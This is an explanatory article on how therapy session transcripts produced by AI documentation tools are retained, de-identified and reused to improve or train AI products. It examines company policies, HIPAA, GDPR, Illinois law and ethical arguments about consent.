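# Consent and Contextual Integrity in Training Mental Health AI on Therapy Sessions

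## How a therapy session becomes training data

Many psychotherapists in the United States now use software to write up their sessions. A documentation tool, also called an AI scribe, listens to or transcribes a session and then drafts the clinician's note. In the process it creates a session transcript, a near-verbatim record of what the client and therapist said, which most therapy did not previously produce. Online therapy platforms, where clients often type to their therapists, have collected similar records for years. Such text is valuable to AI companies, which can use it to improve the note-writing software or to build companion systems, which are chatbots offered for continuing conversation and emotional support, whether or not they are sold as mental health care.

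Clients speak to a therapist in confidence and for the sake of their own treatment. Using health information for any purpose other than the care for which a clinician collected it is called secondary use, and therapists, companies and ethicists disagree about the secondary use of therapy sessions. They dispute whether each client must consent, and to what. The dispute also concerns what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, the principle that information should flow only as the norms of its original social setting allow. Both issues depend on where the data from a session goes afterward, which differs a good deal between companies.

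### From the session to the stored transcript

In one session, a hypothetical client who works nights as a nurse in a small town talks about her brother's overdose, a fire at the family bakery and her supervisor's affair. Her therapist uses Note Taker, a documentation tool from SimplePractice, which makes practice management software for therapists. SimplePractice says that it serves more than 250,000 practitioners and that they held over 125 million sessions in 2025, a count that includes sessions where Note Taker wasn't used.

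The therapist starts the recording. In a video session, the nurse will see no noticeable change on her screen, according to SimplePractice's *Note Taker FAQs*. She may have signed a consent form beforehand. SimplePractice's *Preparing to use Note Taker* includes a template for one, but the company leaves each practice to work out what its state requires.

Software turns the audio into text, and the company deletes the audio once the transcript exists. A language model, Anthropic's Claude, then drafts a progress note, the short clinical summary of a session that goes into the client's record. The nurse's note might include distress over a relative's overdose, tension at work, poor sleep and a review of coping strategies. It could well omit the bakery and the affair, since an insurer doesn't need those details. The transcript includes everything she said, in her own words, along with the therapist's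 replies.

Some therapists also keep psychotherapy notes. US law defines these as a therapist's notes on the content of a session, kept separate from the rest of the record, and gives them special protection. SimplePractice retains only the transcript for product improvement, and excludes psychotherapy notes and both draft and signed progress notes.

The therapist has up to seven days to check the draft against the transcript, edit it and sign it. According to SimplePractice's *Transcript retention FAQs*, the company then permanently deletes the transcript if the therapist has opted out of retention. Otherwise, it de-identifies the transcript and keeps it.

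A model contract from HHS, the US health department, defines de-identifying health information as altering it until it meets the requirements of a legal standard. A record can meet those requirements and still describe someone a neighbour would recognise. SimplePractice follows the Safe Harbor method, which requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, dates more exact than a year and most places smaller than a state. According to SimplePractice (2026), three machine-learning tools search each transcript for identifiers, using patterns, linguistic cues and rules specific to the company's business, and replace what they find with generic placeholders. In the company's example, the client's name, address, phone number and appointment date disappear, but the mentions of her anxiety, her move to a new apartment and her Prozac remain.

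The same procedure would remove the nurse's name, the town, the name of the bakery and the date of the fire. It could still leave a night-shift nurse whose brother overdosed, whose family's bakery burned and whose supervisor is having an affair, and half the town could probably identify her from those details. SimplePractice concedes that life events in free text might identify someone and says it also screens for and removes "unique stories", but it gives no criterion for uniqueness and no error rate. If the screen worked perfectly on this session, it would remove most of what she came to talk about and much of what made the transcript a useful example of therapy.

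The company also "de-couples" the transcript by storing the text apart from any account, client or appointment number and mixing it with other transcripts. This protects the nurse from an employee who looks her up by name. But it also means SimplePractice can no longer find her transcript, so it refuses deletion requests from clients who later change their minds.

### Four kinds of reuse

Once the transcript is in the pool, a company can use it in several quite different ways, most of which are called "training" in public debate.

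The most modest use is checking the product's quality. Someone compares what the nurse said with what the software wrote to check, for instance, whether the note attributes the overdose to her brother or to her. Spring Health's *How Your Session Recording Is (and Isn't) Used* says that the company, a mental health provider, deletes the raw transcript after a short period and uses a de-identified version for quality monitoring. The software doesn't change unless someone acts on the findings.

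Acting on them often means revising the prompt, the written instructions that the company gives the language model for drafting a note. SimplePractice gives the example of the word "pain", which its tool might take as a bad sign when a client who can talk about pain is making progress. Engineers who notice this in transcripts can rewrite the prompt. Doing so does not change the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, and the nurse's words do not appear in the product unless somebody pastes them into the prompt as an example.

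In *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* (2026), staff at the online therapy company Talkspace report how they built Smart Notes, a documentation tool that produced more than 286,000 notes in its first year. Redaction software stripped identifiers from the session text. Talkspace then sent the text, with a treatment plan and a prompt, to an OpenAI model on Microsoft's servers, which returned a draft and retained nothing. To judge the prompts, the team measured how closely each draft matched the note the therapist finally submitted. They used the Dice–Sørensen coefficient, which is twice the amount of material two texts share divided by their combined size, so identical texts score 100%. They revised the prompts until the average stayed above 90%. The score is a rough guide because it rises both when a draft is accurate and when a busy therapist changes little. But calculating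 it requires only the two notes, so a company can do part of this work without anyone rereading a session.

Fine-tuning does change the model. Engineers supply chosen examples, perhaps a client's remark paired with the therapist's reply, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to bring the model's output closer to them. The nurse's session then changes, usually very slightly, the parameters used in every later user's conversation, and models sometimes retain training examples closely enough for someone to extract them. Upheal, another maker of documentation tools, says it trains its models on a session only if both the therapist and the client have agreed.

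Building a new chatbot differs more in purpose than in technique. A company might fine-tune a model on session records, study the records to write prompts, or do both. The resulting chatbot talks to other people instead of helping the nurse's therapist write notes, and it may one day compete with the therapist for clients.

Which of these uses should worry a client most depends on what she is worried about. If the nurse minds most that a stranger might read about her supervisor, quality checks and prompt revision are the greater risk, because employees may open transcripts to do them, while a fine-tuning run can go ahead without anyone reading them. Fine-tuning and chatbot-building are worse if she minds more that her words have a lasting effect she cannot undo, or that they help to build a substitute for her therapist.

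### What the makers of documentation tools say

SimplePractice's current policy dates from June 2026. Clinicians who already used Note Taker stay opted out unless they choose otherwise. For those who enable it on or after 16 June (some of the company's pages say the 17th), retention is on by default. They can switch it off from their accounts for all clients, one client or a single session. The nurse can ask her therapist to do this, but she first has to know the option exists, and the company leaves it to clinicians to share its client guide.

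SimplePractice is emphatic that it does not train a model. A spokesperson told ClearHealthCosts (2026), a news site that covers the business of health care, that "No AI system learns directly from session content". The word "directly" is accurate, since the product improves through employees, who learn from the transcripts and rewrite its instructions. The spokesperson added that SimplePractice uses no transcript data to build clinical decision-making tools or any product designed to deliver therapy. However, the company retains transcripts to improve Note Taker "and other AI-powered features", including its Care Aide package. One component of Care Aide drafts treatment plans for the clinician to approve, and it may count as a decision-making tool, depending on who defines the term.

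The contract that clinicians accept is also looser than these assurances. SimplePractice's *Business Associate Agreement* lets the company use de-identified information in any way the law allows. Its statements about training describe its current practice, which it could change without breaking that clause. In May 2025, *Navigating AI in therapy* (Barron, 2025) told SimplePractice's customers that the company was not storing transcripts beyond the review period and would not start until it had built a way to opt out. The company has since built the opt-out and begun storing transcripts, so a client who read the guide in 2025 would be mistaken about the default a year later.

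Blueprint, a competitor, makes a broader promise. It states on its privacy page that transcripts and session data "are never used to train AI" and that customers could not opt in even if they wanted to. Its legal documents are less restrictive. Blueprint's *Business Associate Agreement* (2026) allows the company to use de-identified information internally for analytics, product development and improving its services. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) reserves the right to use de-identified data to improve "models used as part of the Services". In its terms for clinics, Blueprint promises not to train AI models on their data "outside the provision of the Services", a qualification missing from the public promise.

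These statements may be consistent. Blueprint could be using de-identified text to revise prompts and loosely describing that as improving models. Or it could regard text as no longer "your data" once it has removed the identifiers, since its policy treats de-identified data as neither personal information nor protected health information. In that case, the promise never to train on a therapist's data would not cover the de-identified copy. The wording does not make clear which explanation is right. Clinicians do have control over how long Blueprint keeps the original transcript. Villamagna's help page for Blueprint customers describes settings that range from keeping transcripts indefinitely to deleting each one once the note exists, although the company was still extending these settings to all organisations.

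Salman, a representative of Berries, a smaller company, told Michigan Public (2026) that session content "remains private and is not repurposed for training". The company deletes audio immediately and stores transcripts on servers in the United States. Salman's statement rules out fine-tuning and training a new chatbot, but it would still allow quality checks and prompt revision, which SimplePractice insists is not training.

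Grow Therapy, which keeps audio and transcripts for up to 30 days, tells clients that it does not use their data to train "external, third-party AI models". This wording does not rule out training the company's own models, though a client could easily read it as a promise about all models.

### Talkspace and the records behind Tee

Talkspace, by contrast, has said openly that it built a chatbot from its records. In early June 2026, it launched Tee, a companion system that it calls a mental health guide and not therapy. According to *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, the company built Tee on about 450 million pieces of therapy-related data, including diagnoses, interventions, treatment goals and appointment notes. Clinicians also tested and trained the model.

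An earlier set of figures is quite different. Talkspace's chief executive, Jon Cohen, told an investment conference in 2025 that the company held "8 billion words, 140 million messages, 6.2 million assessments". Proof News reported his remarks in *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*, an investigation prompted by a case in which a client's former employer obtained her messages. The two sets of figures need not conflict, because they count different things. Messages average about 57 words if all 8 billion words come from them. A "piece of data" could be a message, a diagnosis code or one line of a treatment plan. If the 450 million included every message and assessment, those would make up a little under a third of it, and the rest would be other clinical entries. If it excluded messages, all of it would be clinical entries.

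So the figures cannot show whether clients' messages were used to train Tee. Proof News reported, citing Cohen's remarks on an earnings call, that the data had helped train a "therapy companion" due for release later in 2026, a description that fits Tee. Talkspace discloses in its privacy policy that it uses chat, audio and video communications to "develop new products". There is also a precedent, since Talkspace's staff state in *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* that "model development" for Smart Notes drew on de-identified therapy transcripts. The only contrary evidence is the list in Becker's Behavioral Health, which omits messages but is not presented as complete. Messages were probably part of the training data, but the full contents of that data remain unknown, and Talkspace did not respond to Proof News's requests for comment.

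The training method is also unclear. "Trained" and "built on" could mean fine-tuning, but the company's staff use such language loosely. In the Smart Notes paper, they write of model development but describe revising prompts for a model that OpenAI had already trained. According to the same paper, a client had to consent specifically to Smart Notes before her therapist could use it, but for research and product development, Talkspace relied on her acceptance of the privacy policy when she opened her account. If the nurse had used Talkspace, she would have accepted that policy before writing anything about her brother.

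### Slingshot AI and "expert data"

Slingshot AI, a New York company, launched its chatbot Ash in July 2025 as "the first AI designed for therapy". According to ClearHealthCosts, the company's website describes Ash as "trained on large-scale dataset of proprietary expert data". A reader can learn from this phrase that Slingshot controls the data and that experts were involved, but not whether any of the words came from clients. Experts produce data when they treat people, but also when they write example dialogues or grade a chatbot's replies. Role-play is another source. Meomind, which sells access to recorded sessions, films therapists working with actors or former patients.

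Frederic Reamer, an emeritus professor of social work who has written a book on AI in behavioural health, told ClearHealthCosts his general impression was that some companies first refine their models on large sets of "allegedly anonymized" clinical encounters and then pay therapists to assess the results. He gave Ash as an example, based on what he had read. This is a reasonable guess from someone who knows the field, but it does not establish where Slingshot's data came from.

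In about 2024, an anonymous website offered people in therapy $50 for 45 minutes of clear audio from a session, according to WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated*. The psychologist Jessica Jackson and her colleagues assumed that the buyer was training a language model, but nobody found out who it was. Some clients recorded and sold their sessions without their therapists' knowledge or consent.

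### What outsiders can and cannot check

Talkspace is the only one of these companies documented to have developed a chatbot from the records of real clients' care. SimplePractice's documented policy is to retain transcripts and use them to revise prompts, but it denies training models on them. Blueprint and Berries store transcripts and also deny training on them, though Blueprint reserves the right to use de-identified data in ways it does not mention in its public promise. The documentation shows that Slingshot trained a model, but not whose words it used. Upheal says it trains on sessions with both parties' permission.

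Nearly all of this account relies on the companies' own statements. A therapist can confirm that a retention setting is off but cannot see what happens on the company's servers afterwards. Users also cannot infer much from the product, because a better draft note looks the same whether engineers rewrote a prompt or fine-tuned a model. Checking those statements would require access to the stored transcripts and the logs of training runs, which companies do not normally give to customers, let alone to therapy clients.

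Even clinicians inside a large health system can have trouble finding out how session data is handled. Kaiser Permanente uses a documentation tool from the company Abridge in mental health visits, and says that it keeps recordings for no more than 14 days and does not use the data to train AI. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser social worker on a union bargaining committee, said that managers declined when she asked them to show how the safeguards work. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, told the same reporters that contracts between health systems and AI suppliers vary widely on training, retention and what happens to data when the contract ends, and that patients often know little about them.

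The company that holds a transcript can also change owners. Universal Health Services, a hospital company, completed its purchase of Talkspace in 2026 for about $835 million, and Blueprint's privacy policy lets it transfer users' information to a new owner. The nurse's therapist may have chosen a company for its promises, but a different company may later hold the transcript.

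## The view that lawful de-identification is enough

When asked whether a client consented, companies that keep session transcripts can answer that the stored text is no longer about the client. They argue that once software has removed the identifying details, what remains is an example of a therapy session, which the law lets them use. SimplePractice made a similar argument when ClearHealthCosts asked whether it complied with the US rule that limits the use of health information to the minimum necessary. A spokesperson replied that the company "does not use protected health information to improve Note Taker", since it de-identifies each transcript before keeping it.

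The nurse might well accept this. Her greatest fear would be that her supervisor, her family or an insurer will read the transcript and know it is hers. If nobody can connect the text to her, she can't lose her job or face a quarrel at home because of it.

She also has something to gain. Her progress note may reach insurers and later clinicians, and errors in it can hurt her. ClearHealthCosts reports that AI notes from Alma, another practice management company, mentioned suicidal thoughts or sexual abuse when nobody had raised them in the session. (Alma said it was working to correct the problem.) A company that keeps transcripts can catch such errors. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* also proposes using stored transcripts for clinical audit and patient safety. According to WNYC's *Therapists are using AI to take notes*, the companies that sell these tools say the software saves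 therapists hours of administrative work each week.

Supporters of this view also argue that companies would have little reason to de-identify text if the law restricted it just as tightly afterward.

### How the law releases a transcript

The main US law on health privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. Its Privacy Rule applies to "covered entities", which HHS defines as health plans, clearinghouses and any provider who conducts certain standard transactions electronically. Most therapists who bill insurers are covered entities. A therapist who takes only direct payment may fall outside HIPAA, but state law and professional ethics still apply.

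A company that handles protected health information for a covered entity is a "business associate". It must sign a business associate agreement and may use the information only as that agreement or the law permits. The maker of a documentation tool is almost always a business associate.

According to HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information and then use it*, a business associate may de-identify protected health information only if its agreement says so, because removing identifiers is itself a use of that information. HHS was writing about organisations that exchange records between providers, but the reasoning applies equally to a company that drafts notes. Once the company has properly de-identified the information, it may use it "for any purpose", subject to other laws.

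The HIPAA Privacy Rule does not require anyone to ask the client before session records are de-identified. The rule, as reproduced in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *§164.502 Uses and disclosures of protected health information* (2026), lets a therapist give a business associate protected information to de-identify, even if the therapist will never use the result. eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* lists the creation of de-identified information among "health care operations", the routine activities that a provider can carry out without a patient's authorisation. The company's authority to de-identify the records comes from its contract with the therapist.

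The therapist could in principle refuse. In its model contract, HHS advises the parties to state whether the business associate may de-identify information, and suggests that they also specify how it will do so and what it may do with the result. Contracts differ on this. One clause in Law Insider's *Common use of De-Identification Clause in Contracts* lets the business associate de-identify "any and all" protected information, while another, in Law Insider's *Common use of De-Identified Data Clause in Contracts*, forbids it unless the service agreement provides otherwise. A hospital group can bargain for the second clause, but a therapist in solo practice who signs up online will usually have to accept the company's standard terms.

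In Foley's *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care*, lawyers who advise health systems and AI vendors write that training a model on identifiable records generally requires each patient's authorisation, unless the company can make a strong case that the training counts as the provider's own health care operations. That case is hard to make when the company is building a product for everyone. Companies therefore have a reason to de-identify the records, since they then need neither the authorisation nor the argument. But Foley also warns that vendors often fail to follow either of the two legal methods of de-identification strictly, and a company that falls short still holds protected health information, even if its privacy page says otherwise.

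Once a company complies, its legal duties mostly end. HHS's *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified*, which concerns cloud storage companies, explains that the Security Rule, the part of HIPAA that requires technical safeguards, does not apply to de-identified information either. The company also doesn't need a contract that forbids recipients to re-identify anyone. HIPAA would allow SimplePractice to sell its pool of transcripts. It says that it neither sells nor shares them, but this is company policy, not a legal requirement. If a covered entity or business associate works out whom a record describes, HIPAA again requires it to protect that record, but HIPAA places no such duty on an outside buyer who is neither.

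### What the two methods require

Information is legally de-identified if it does not identify a person and there is no reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to do so. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* sets out two ways a company can meet this standard.

Under Expert Determination, a person with statistical training must conclude that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could use the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, to identify someone. The expert must also document the methods and results. For the nurse's transcript, the expert would have to consider whether a recipient could find the bakery fire in a local newspaper.

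Safe Harbor, which SimplePractice uses, replaces that judgement with the list of 18 identifiers to remove. The company must also have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify the person. This is cheaper and easier to check, and HHS says it is meant to give covered entities a simple method. But the list was plainly designed for forms and databases, and it is poorly suited to conversation.

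The list covers, for example, the names of the client and of her relatives, employers and household members. That includes the nurse's brother and the hospital that employs her. Her supervisor, whose affair she described, arguably isn't covered, so the rule might let a company keep the supervisor's name as long as it did not help to identify the nurse. SimplePractice's tools aim to replace names generally, so in practice they would probably remove the supervisor's too. But HIPAA protects the patient, and it protects the other people she talks about only as far as her own privacy requires. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of documentation tools in general practice, points out that such third parties never consented to a recording and urges developers to consider how they handle mentions of them.

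The list's last item is any other "unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". HHS's example is a patient whose occupation is current president of the state university. Neither being a night-shift nurse nor having a brother who overdosed is unique. The combination could identify this client, and it falls under the actual-knowledge condition.

HHS interprets the condition narrowly. Actual knowledge means "clear and direct knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone, and knowing about studies in which researchers re-identified similar records does not count. HHS acknowledges that clinical narratives about a patient's history or lifestyle may readily reveal who she is, but it requires the company to act only when it actually knows that a particular record poses this risk. A company that processes transcripts automatically and rarely reads them is less likely to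 know.

HHS's examples set some limit on this, because a risk can be so obvious that the company "must have concluded" that the record identified someone. In one example, a patient gave birth to an unusually large number of babies, and the covered entity knew that the press had reported it. The bakery fire might be just as easy to look up, but a software company several states away has probably never heard of it. So the nurse's transcript could meet the Safe Harbor standard, even though an expert who considered what a recipient could find out might conclude that the same text was not de-identified. HHS itself describes the risk that remains under both methods as very small but "not zero".

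### Is a transcript a psychotherapy note?

The companies' argument has a weak point in US law, which gives psychotherapy notes special protection. A session transcript resembles those notes in the most important way, because it records what the client said.

The full definition in the eCFR covers notes documenting or analysing the contents of a counselling conversation that a mental health professional records "in any medium", provided the professional keeps them separate from the rest of the medical record. It excludes session times, test results, medication details and summaries of topics such as diagnosis, symptoms and progress. Lathrop GPM's *Are the Notes “Psychotherapy Notes” Under HIPAA?* (2024), a law firm's flowchart, turns the definition into yes-or-no questions.

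A transcript easily meets some of these conditions, since it documents the conversation and a computer file is a medium. Whether it is separate depends on how the practice and the company store it. It is harder to say whether a mental health professional recorded it. One could argue that the therapist did, using software as she might once have used a tape recorder. But "notes" suggests that somebody chose what to write down, and a transcript includes medication and session times along with everything else. The definition dates from 2000, and its wording does not settle whether a transcript qualifies. Twofold, which sells a documentation tool, itself raises the question and warns that therapists may be filing such transcripts as ordinary medical records without realising the risk.

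If a transcript does qualify, the nurse would probably have to sign an authorisation before the company could de-identify it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2020) requires an authorisation for "any use or disclosure" of psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions, such as the therapist's own use for treatment and the supervised training of students. De-identification is not one of the exceptions. Since HHS counts de-identification as a use, and the requirement applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the Privacy Rule, the general permission to de-identify would not exempt the company. This is an inference from provisions that do not mention AI, and a company could contest it.

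The practical difference would be large. An authorisation must describe the information and each purpose in plain language, name the recipients, state an expiry date or event, and tell the client how to revoke it. The therapist could not include it in her intake forms, because the rule allows an authorisation for psychotherapy notes to be combined only with another of the same kind. She also could not refuse to treat a client who declined. A default setting that retains transcripts until somebody objects would meet none of these requirements. Under HHS guidance, a therapist generally needs authorisation to show these notes even to another clinician treating the same client.

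Companies can reply that regulators are unlikely to have meant every transcript to count as a psychotherapy note. The exception for the therapist's own use covers treatment but not billing, and progress notes serve both purposes. Under this reading, the routine task of drafting a note for an insurer from a transcript would become legally doubtful.

If a transcript does not qualify as psychotherapy notes, it is ordinary protected health information, and a contract clause plus Safe Harbor is enough. Oddly, a therapist's half-page of private notes would then have stronger protection than a verbatim record of the same session. SimplePractice's retention policy already follows that division. Clients have no HIPAA right to see psychotherapy notes but can generally see records that clinicians use to make decisions about them, so the nurse could perhaps ask for the transcript while it exists. A lawyer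 could perhaps ask for it too. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* notes that transcripts might be sought in a complaint or malpractice case, and that their status relative to the formal health record is unresolved.

The definition's wording somewhat favours the companies, but its purpose favours the client. Until HHS or a court decides, a cautious therapist would get a separate signature.

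### Why ethics committees often have no say

US rules often allow researchers to use therapy sessions without review by an independent ethics committee. The federal regulations on human-subjects research protect living people with whom researchers interact or whose identifiable private information they obtain. If the researchers receive only de-identified transcripts and cannot readily work out whose they are, the study legally has no human subjects.

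Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, relied on this rule. They used language models to score empathy, rapport and self-disclosure in 1,610 therapy sessions from a commercial archive, Alexander Street. The team received the transcripts without identifiers and had no key linking them to clients. Citing guidance from the US National Institutes of Health, the team concluded that the study was not human-subjects research and needed no committee review.

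All those sessions came from 37 clients, an average of more than 43 each. The rule depends on whether the researchers can identify the clients and does not take into account the clients' wishes about the study. Chen and colleagues still stated that the company whose model scored the sessions does not train on what customers submit. They may have done so only because their licence for the archive limited them to non-commercial uses. But readers would hardly need that assurance if everyone agreed that de-identification was enough.

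Product development gets even less scrutiny. HIPAA defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", so a company that revises its own prompts can say it is only improving its product rather than doing research. The federal human-subjects regulations apply mainly to research that the government funds or conducts.

### European law asks more before it lets go

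The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also stops applying once data is anonymous, but data only counts as anonymous if the person can't be identified by any means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Removing a fixed list of identifiers is not enough on its own. A transcript with placeholders for names will often fail this test and remain personal data. Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych (2025), in *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models*, point out that the detailed stories people tell in therapy can identify them even after the obvious identifiers are removed. They add that European law classes speech recordings as personal data, since a voice can reveal a speaker's identity, health and background.

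The GDPR also treats health data as one of its "special categories", which companies may not process unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, the provision of care and, under certain conditions, scientific research. A company that wanted to train a commercial chatbot on European therapy sessions would need both an exception and a general legal basis, even for anonymising the sessions.

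HIPAA does not address whether a model trained on records is itself a record. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To claim that a model is anonymous, the developer has to show that the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, whether deliberately or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. The Board added that unlawful training can make later use of a model unlawful, unless the model is anonymous.

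In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice moved somewhat towards the companies' position. In *EDPS v SRB*, an EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A developer that received coded transcripts might therefore fall outside the GDPR, if the stories in them did not identify anyone.

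But the court also held that the agency's duty to tell commenters who would receive their comments depended on whether the agency could identify them, not on whether Deloitte could. A European therapy platform in the same position would have to tell clients about the developer, or at least that kind of recipient, when it collected their words. HIPAA imposes no such duty once the data is de-identified.

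In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to write the court's recipient-by-recipient approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data and to make it easier to develop AI on the basis of a company's "legitimate interests". The EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the new definition. The proposal would also exempt special-category data that remains in a training set despite efforts to keep it out, but this would be of little use to someone who collected therapy transcripts for what they reveal about mental health. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the changes.

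The European Union also allows some reuse of health records without consent. The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will open health records to secondary use, starting in March 2029 for most kinds of data. The permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms. Patients can opt out, but nobody has to ask them first. A public body must approve each application, and applicants must work in a secure computing environment with anonymous data, unless their purpose requires coded records. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising or to make decisions that harm the people described. Very small businesses, including most solo therapists, do not have to supply data, and whether a raw session transcript counts as part of a health record will depend on where it is stored. EU lawmakers have accepted a central part of the companies' case, that society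 may reuse health records without each patient's agreement, but not that a company may grant itself that permission in a contract with the therapist.

### Illinois and BetterHelp

Some US law regulates more than the use of identifiers. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which passed in August 2025 and took effect immediately, bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, but lets licensed professionals use it for support tasks such as keeping records. Before using AI to record or transcribe a session, a therapist must tell the client in writing about the AI and its specific purpose, and get the client's consent.

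The law requires consent to be a clear, affirmative written act that the client can revoke, and accepting general terms of use does not count. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000. In Illinois, then, the nurse's therapist could not rely on a line in her intake paperwork as consent to use Note Taker.

It is less certain how far this applies to reuse. The client consents to the tool's purpose, which a therapist might describe as drafting notes. If the company also keeps the transcript to improve its products, this is arguably a further purpose that the form should have mentioned. The company can argue that the law regulates what professionals do with AI in therapy and does not address text that no longer identifies anyone. The first reading seems closer to the point of requiring a specific purpose, but the statute does not make this explicit.

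In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling company, had promised to keep people's health information private and then passed information about them to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. The data included email addresses and the fact that someone had sought counselling. The FTC's final order, in July 2023, required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million, barred it from sharing health data for advertising and required it to get clear consent before disclosing personal information to third parties for most other purposes. BetterHelp did not admit wrongdoing.

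BetterHelp had "hashed" many of the email addresses, using a formula to turn each into a string of characters. The FTC alleged that the company knew Facebook could match the strings to its own users. HHS's guidance also treats the result of hashing without a secret key as an identifier.

The FTC's case against BetterHelp is a limited precedent for training. It concerned identifiable information used for advertising, and the legal wrong was deception. A company that discloses its reuse of de-identified transcripts has not done what the FTC accused BetterHelp of doing. A company that promises never to train on sessions and then trains on de-identified copies would be in a weaker position, because the FTC can judge a promise by how an ordinary customer would understand it.

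### Whose promise was it?

The FTC enforces companies' promises to their customers, but the nurse relied mainly on her therapist, who told her at the start that what she said would stay between them, apart from a few exceptions such as danger to life. If the therapist never mentioned software improvement, the nurse may have a complaint even if the company complied with every provision of HIPAA. The law permits the company to use a text without her name in it, but the therapist may have promised more than to leave her name out, and a data regulation can't determine what the two of them understood.

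The main objection to treating lawful de-identification as enough is that clients may not understand how their sessions are used, even when the use is legal. ClearHealthCosts reports that the Psychotherapy Action Network, an advocacy group for therapists, told SimplePractice's customers that for many therapists technical compliance with HIPAA is not the whole issue. The group asked whether clients understand that their sessions may help to develop commercial technology. Clients can also feel betrayed without any leak. Molly Quinn, a client in Arkansas, told her therapist that she wanted to look into an AI tool before agreeing to it, then realised that it was already recording her. She told NPR, in a story that WNYC carried, that she "felt completely violated", and she found another therapist. She objected to the recording and not to reuse, but nobody had exposed her secrets, and removing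 her identifiers under Safe Harbor would not have helped her.

Defenders of reuse can answer that confidentiality has never ruled out all sharing of what clients say. Therapists discuss cases with supervisors, usually without names, and the Privacy Rule lets them use even psychotherapy notes to train students in their own programmes. On this view, confidentiality is a promise to protect clients from exposure, and a company that prevents exposure has kept it. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. A client who knows that her therapist has a supervisor may not guess that a software company keeps a copy of the session, and the training exception covers students learning to treat people, which is a different purpose from improving a commercial product.

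SimplePractice told ClearHealthCosts that it had notified clinicians of the change by several routes and that its sample consent form covers retention. If the therapist uses the form, the nurse knows what will happen and can say no, and the promise she receives matches what the company does. If she agrees, her consent meets the objection in her case, but the company lets each therapist decide whether to ask for it.

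## The view that clinical records should serve future patients

Some doctors and ethicists think the therapist doesn't need to ask the nurse for consent. They argue that the nurse owes other patients the use of her records, because her own treatment draws on what clinicians learned from earlier patients. Unlike the companies, they do not claim that a record stops being about her once it has no identifiers.

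Some supporters of this view are quite critical of de-identification. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy* (2021) that de-identification cannot guarantee privacy and has allowed a large, unregulated market in health data to grow. He would let researchers work with records on the condition that they keep them confidential, as a medical team does. He says, "If I want to benefit from someone else's data ..."

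### What patients owe one another

*An ethics framework for a learning health care system* (Faden, Kass and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest statement of this duty. A learning health care system routinely studies the care it gives and changes that care in response. The paper's argument starts from the premise that everyone has an interest in good, fair and affordable care. Such care depends on constantly updated evidence about what works, which the system can't gather efficiently unless nearly everyone takes part. Patients can't fulfill the duty by paying fees or taxes instead, because money can't replace the missing information. Because each patient benefits from what earlier patients contributed, each owes a proportionate contribution in return.

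The duty has limits. It is the last of seven obligations in the framework, and the others include respecting patients' rights and sparing them risks unrelated to their treatment. Faden and colleagues say patients probably must allow reviews of their de-identified records, provided the work is reasonably likely to improve care and the data is secure, but have no duty to join a trial of an experimental device. The health system must tell patients that it is constantly learning from their care, and must ask for consent if a project might worsen that care or add to their burdens. According to *Genomic testing in healthcare*, Kass and Faden also call for engaging patients about these activities and for accountability in putting the results into practice.

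The framework applies the same requirements to research and routine improvement, so a company could not escape them by describing its work as product development. Applying the framework also means considering how much a choice matters to the patient. Its example of a choice that matters little is how often a hospital repeats a simple laboratory test. The nurse probably cares much more about whether a software company keeps the story of her brother's overdose.

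### Records that nobody owns

In 2020 the radiologist David Larson and his Stanford colleagues, including Shah, extended this reasoning to AI. They argued that clinicians record data to treat a patient, and that once they have treated her, that purpose is fulfilled and neither she nor the hospital owns the data in the ordinary sense. In their view, a developer uses the record only to learn about anatomy and disease. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era*, they want researchers to look "through" the data and not "at" the identity of individual patients. They conclude that clinical data should be a public good, available for the benefit of future patients.

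Larson's group would let developers use the data without individual consent where obtaining it would be prohibitively costly or burdensome, and patients would not necessarily be able to opt out. In return, everyone who handles the data becomes its steward, with duties to the patients and the public. Recipients must identify themselves and must not try to identify anyone in the data. Providers may not sell the data, and companies may profit from the algorithms they build but not from the data itself. *Clinical Data Sharing for AI* (Borfitz, 2020) reports that Larson would let providers charge a reasonable access fee but would forbid exclusive deals, and that he thinks the framework also applies to medical data other than scans.

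### The duty of easy rescue

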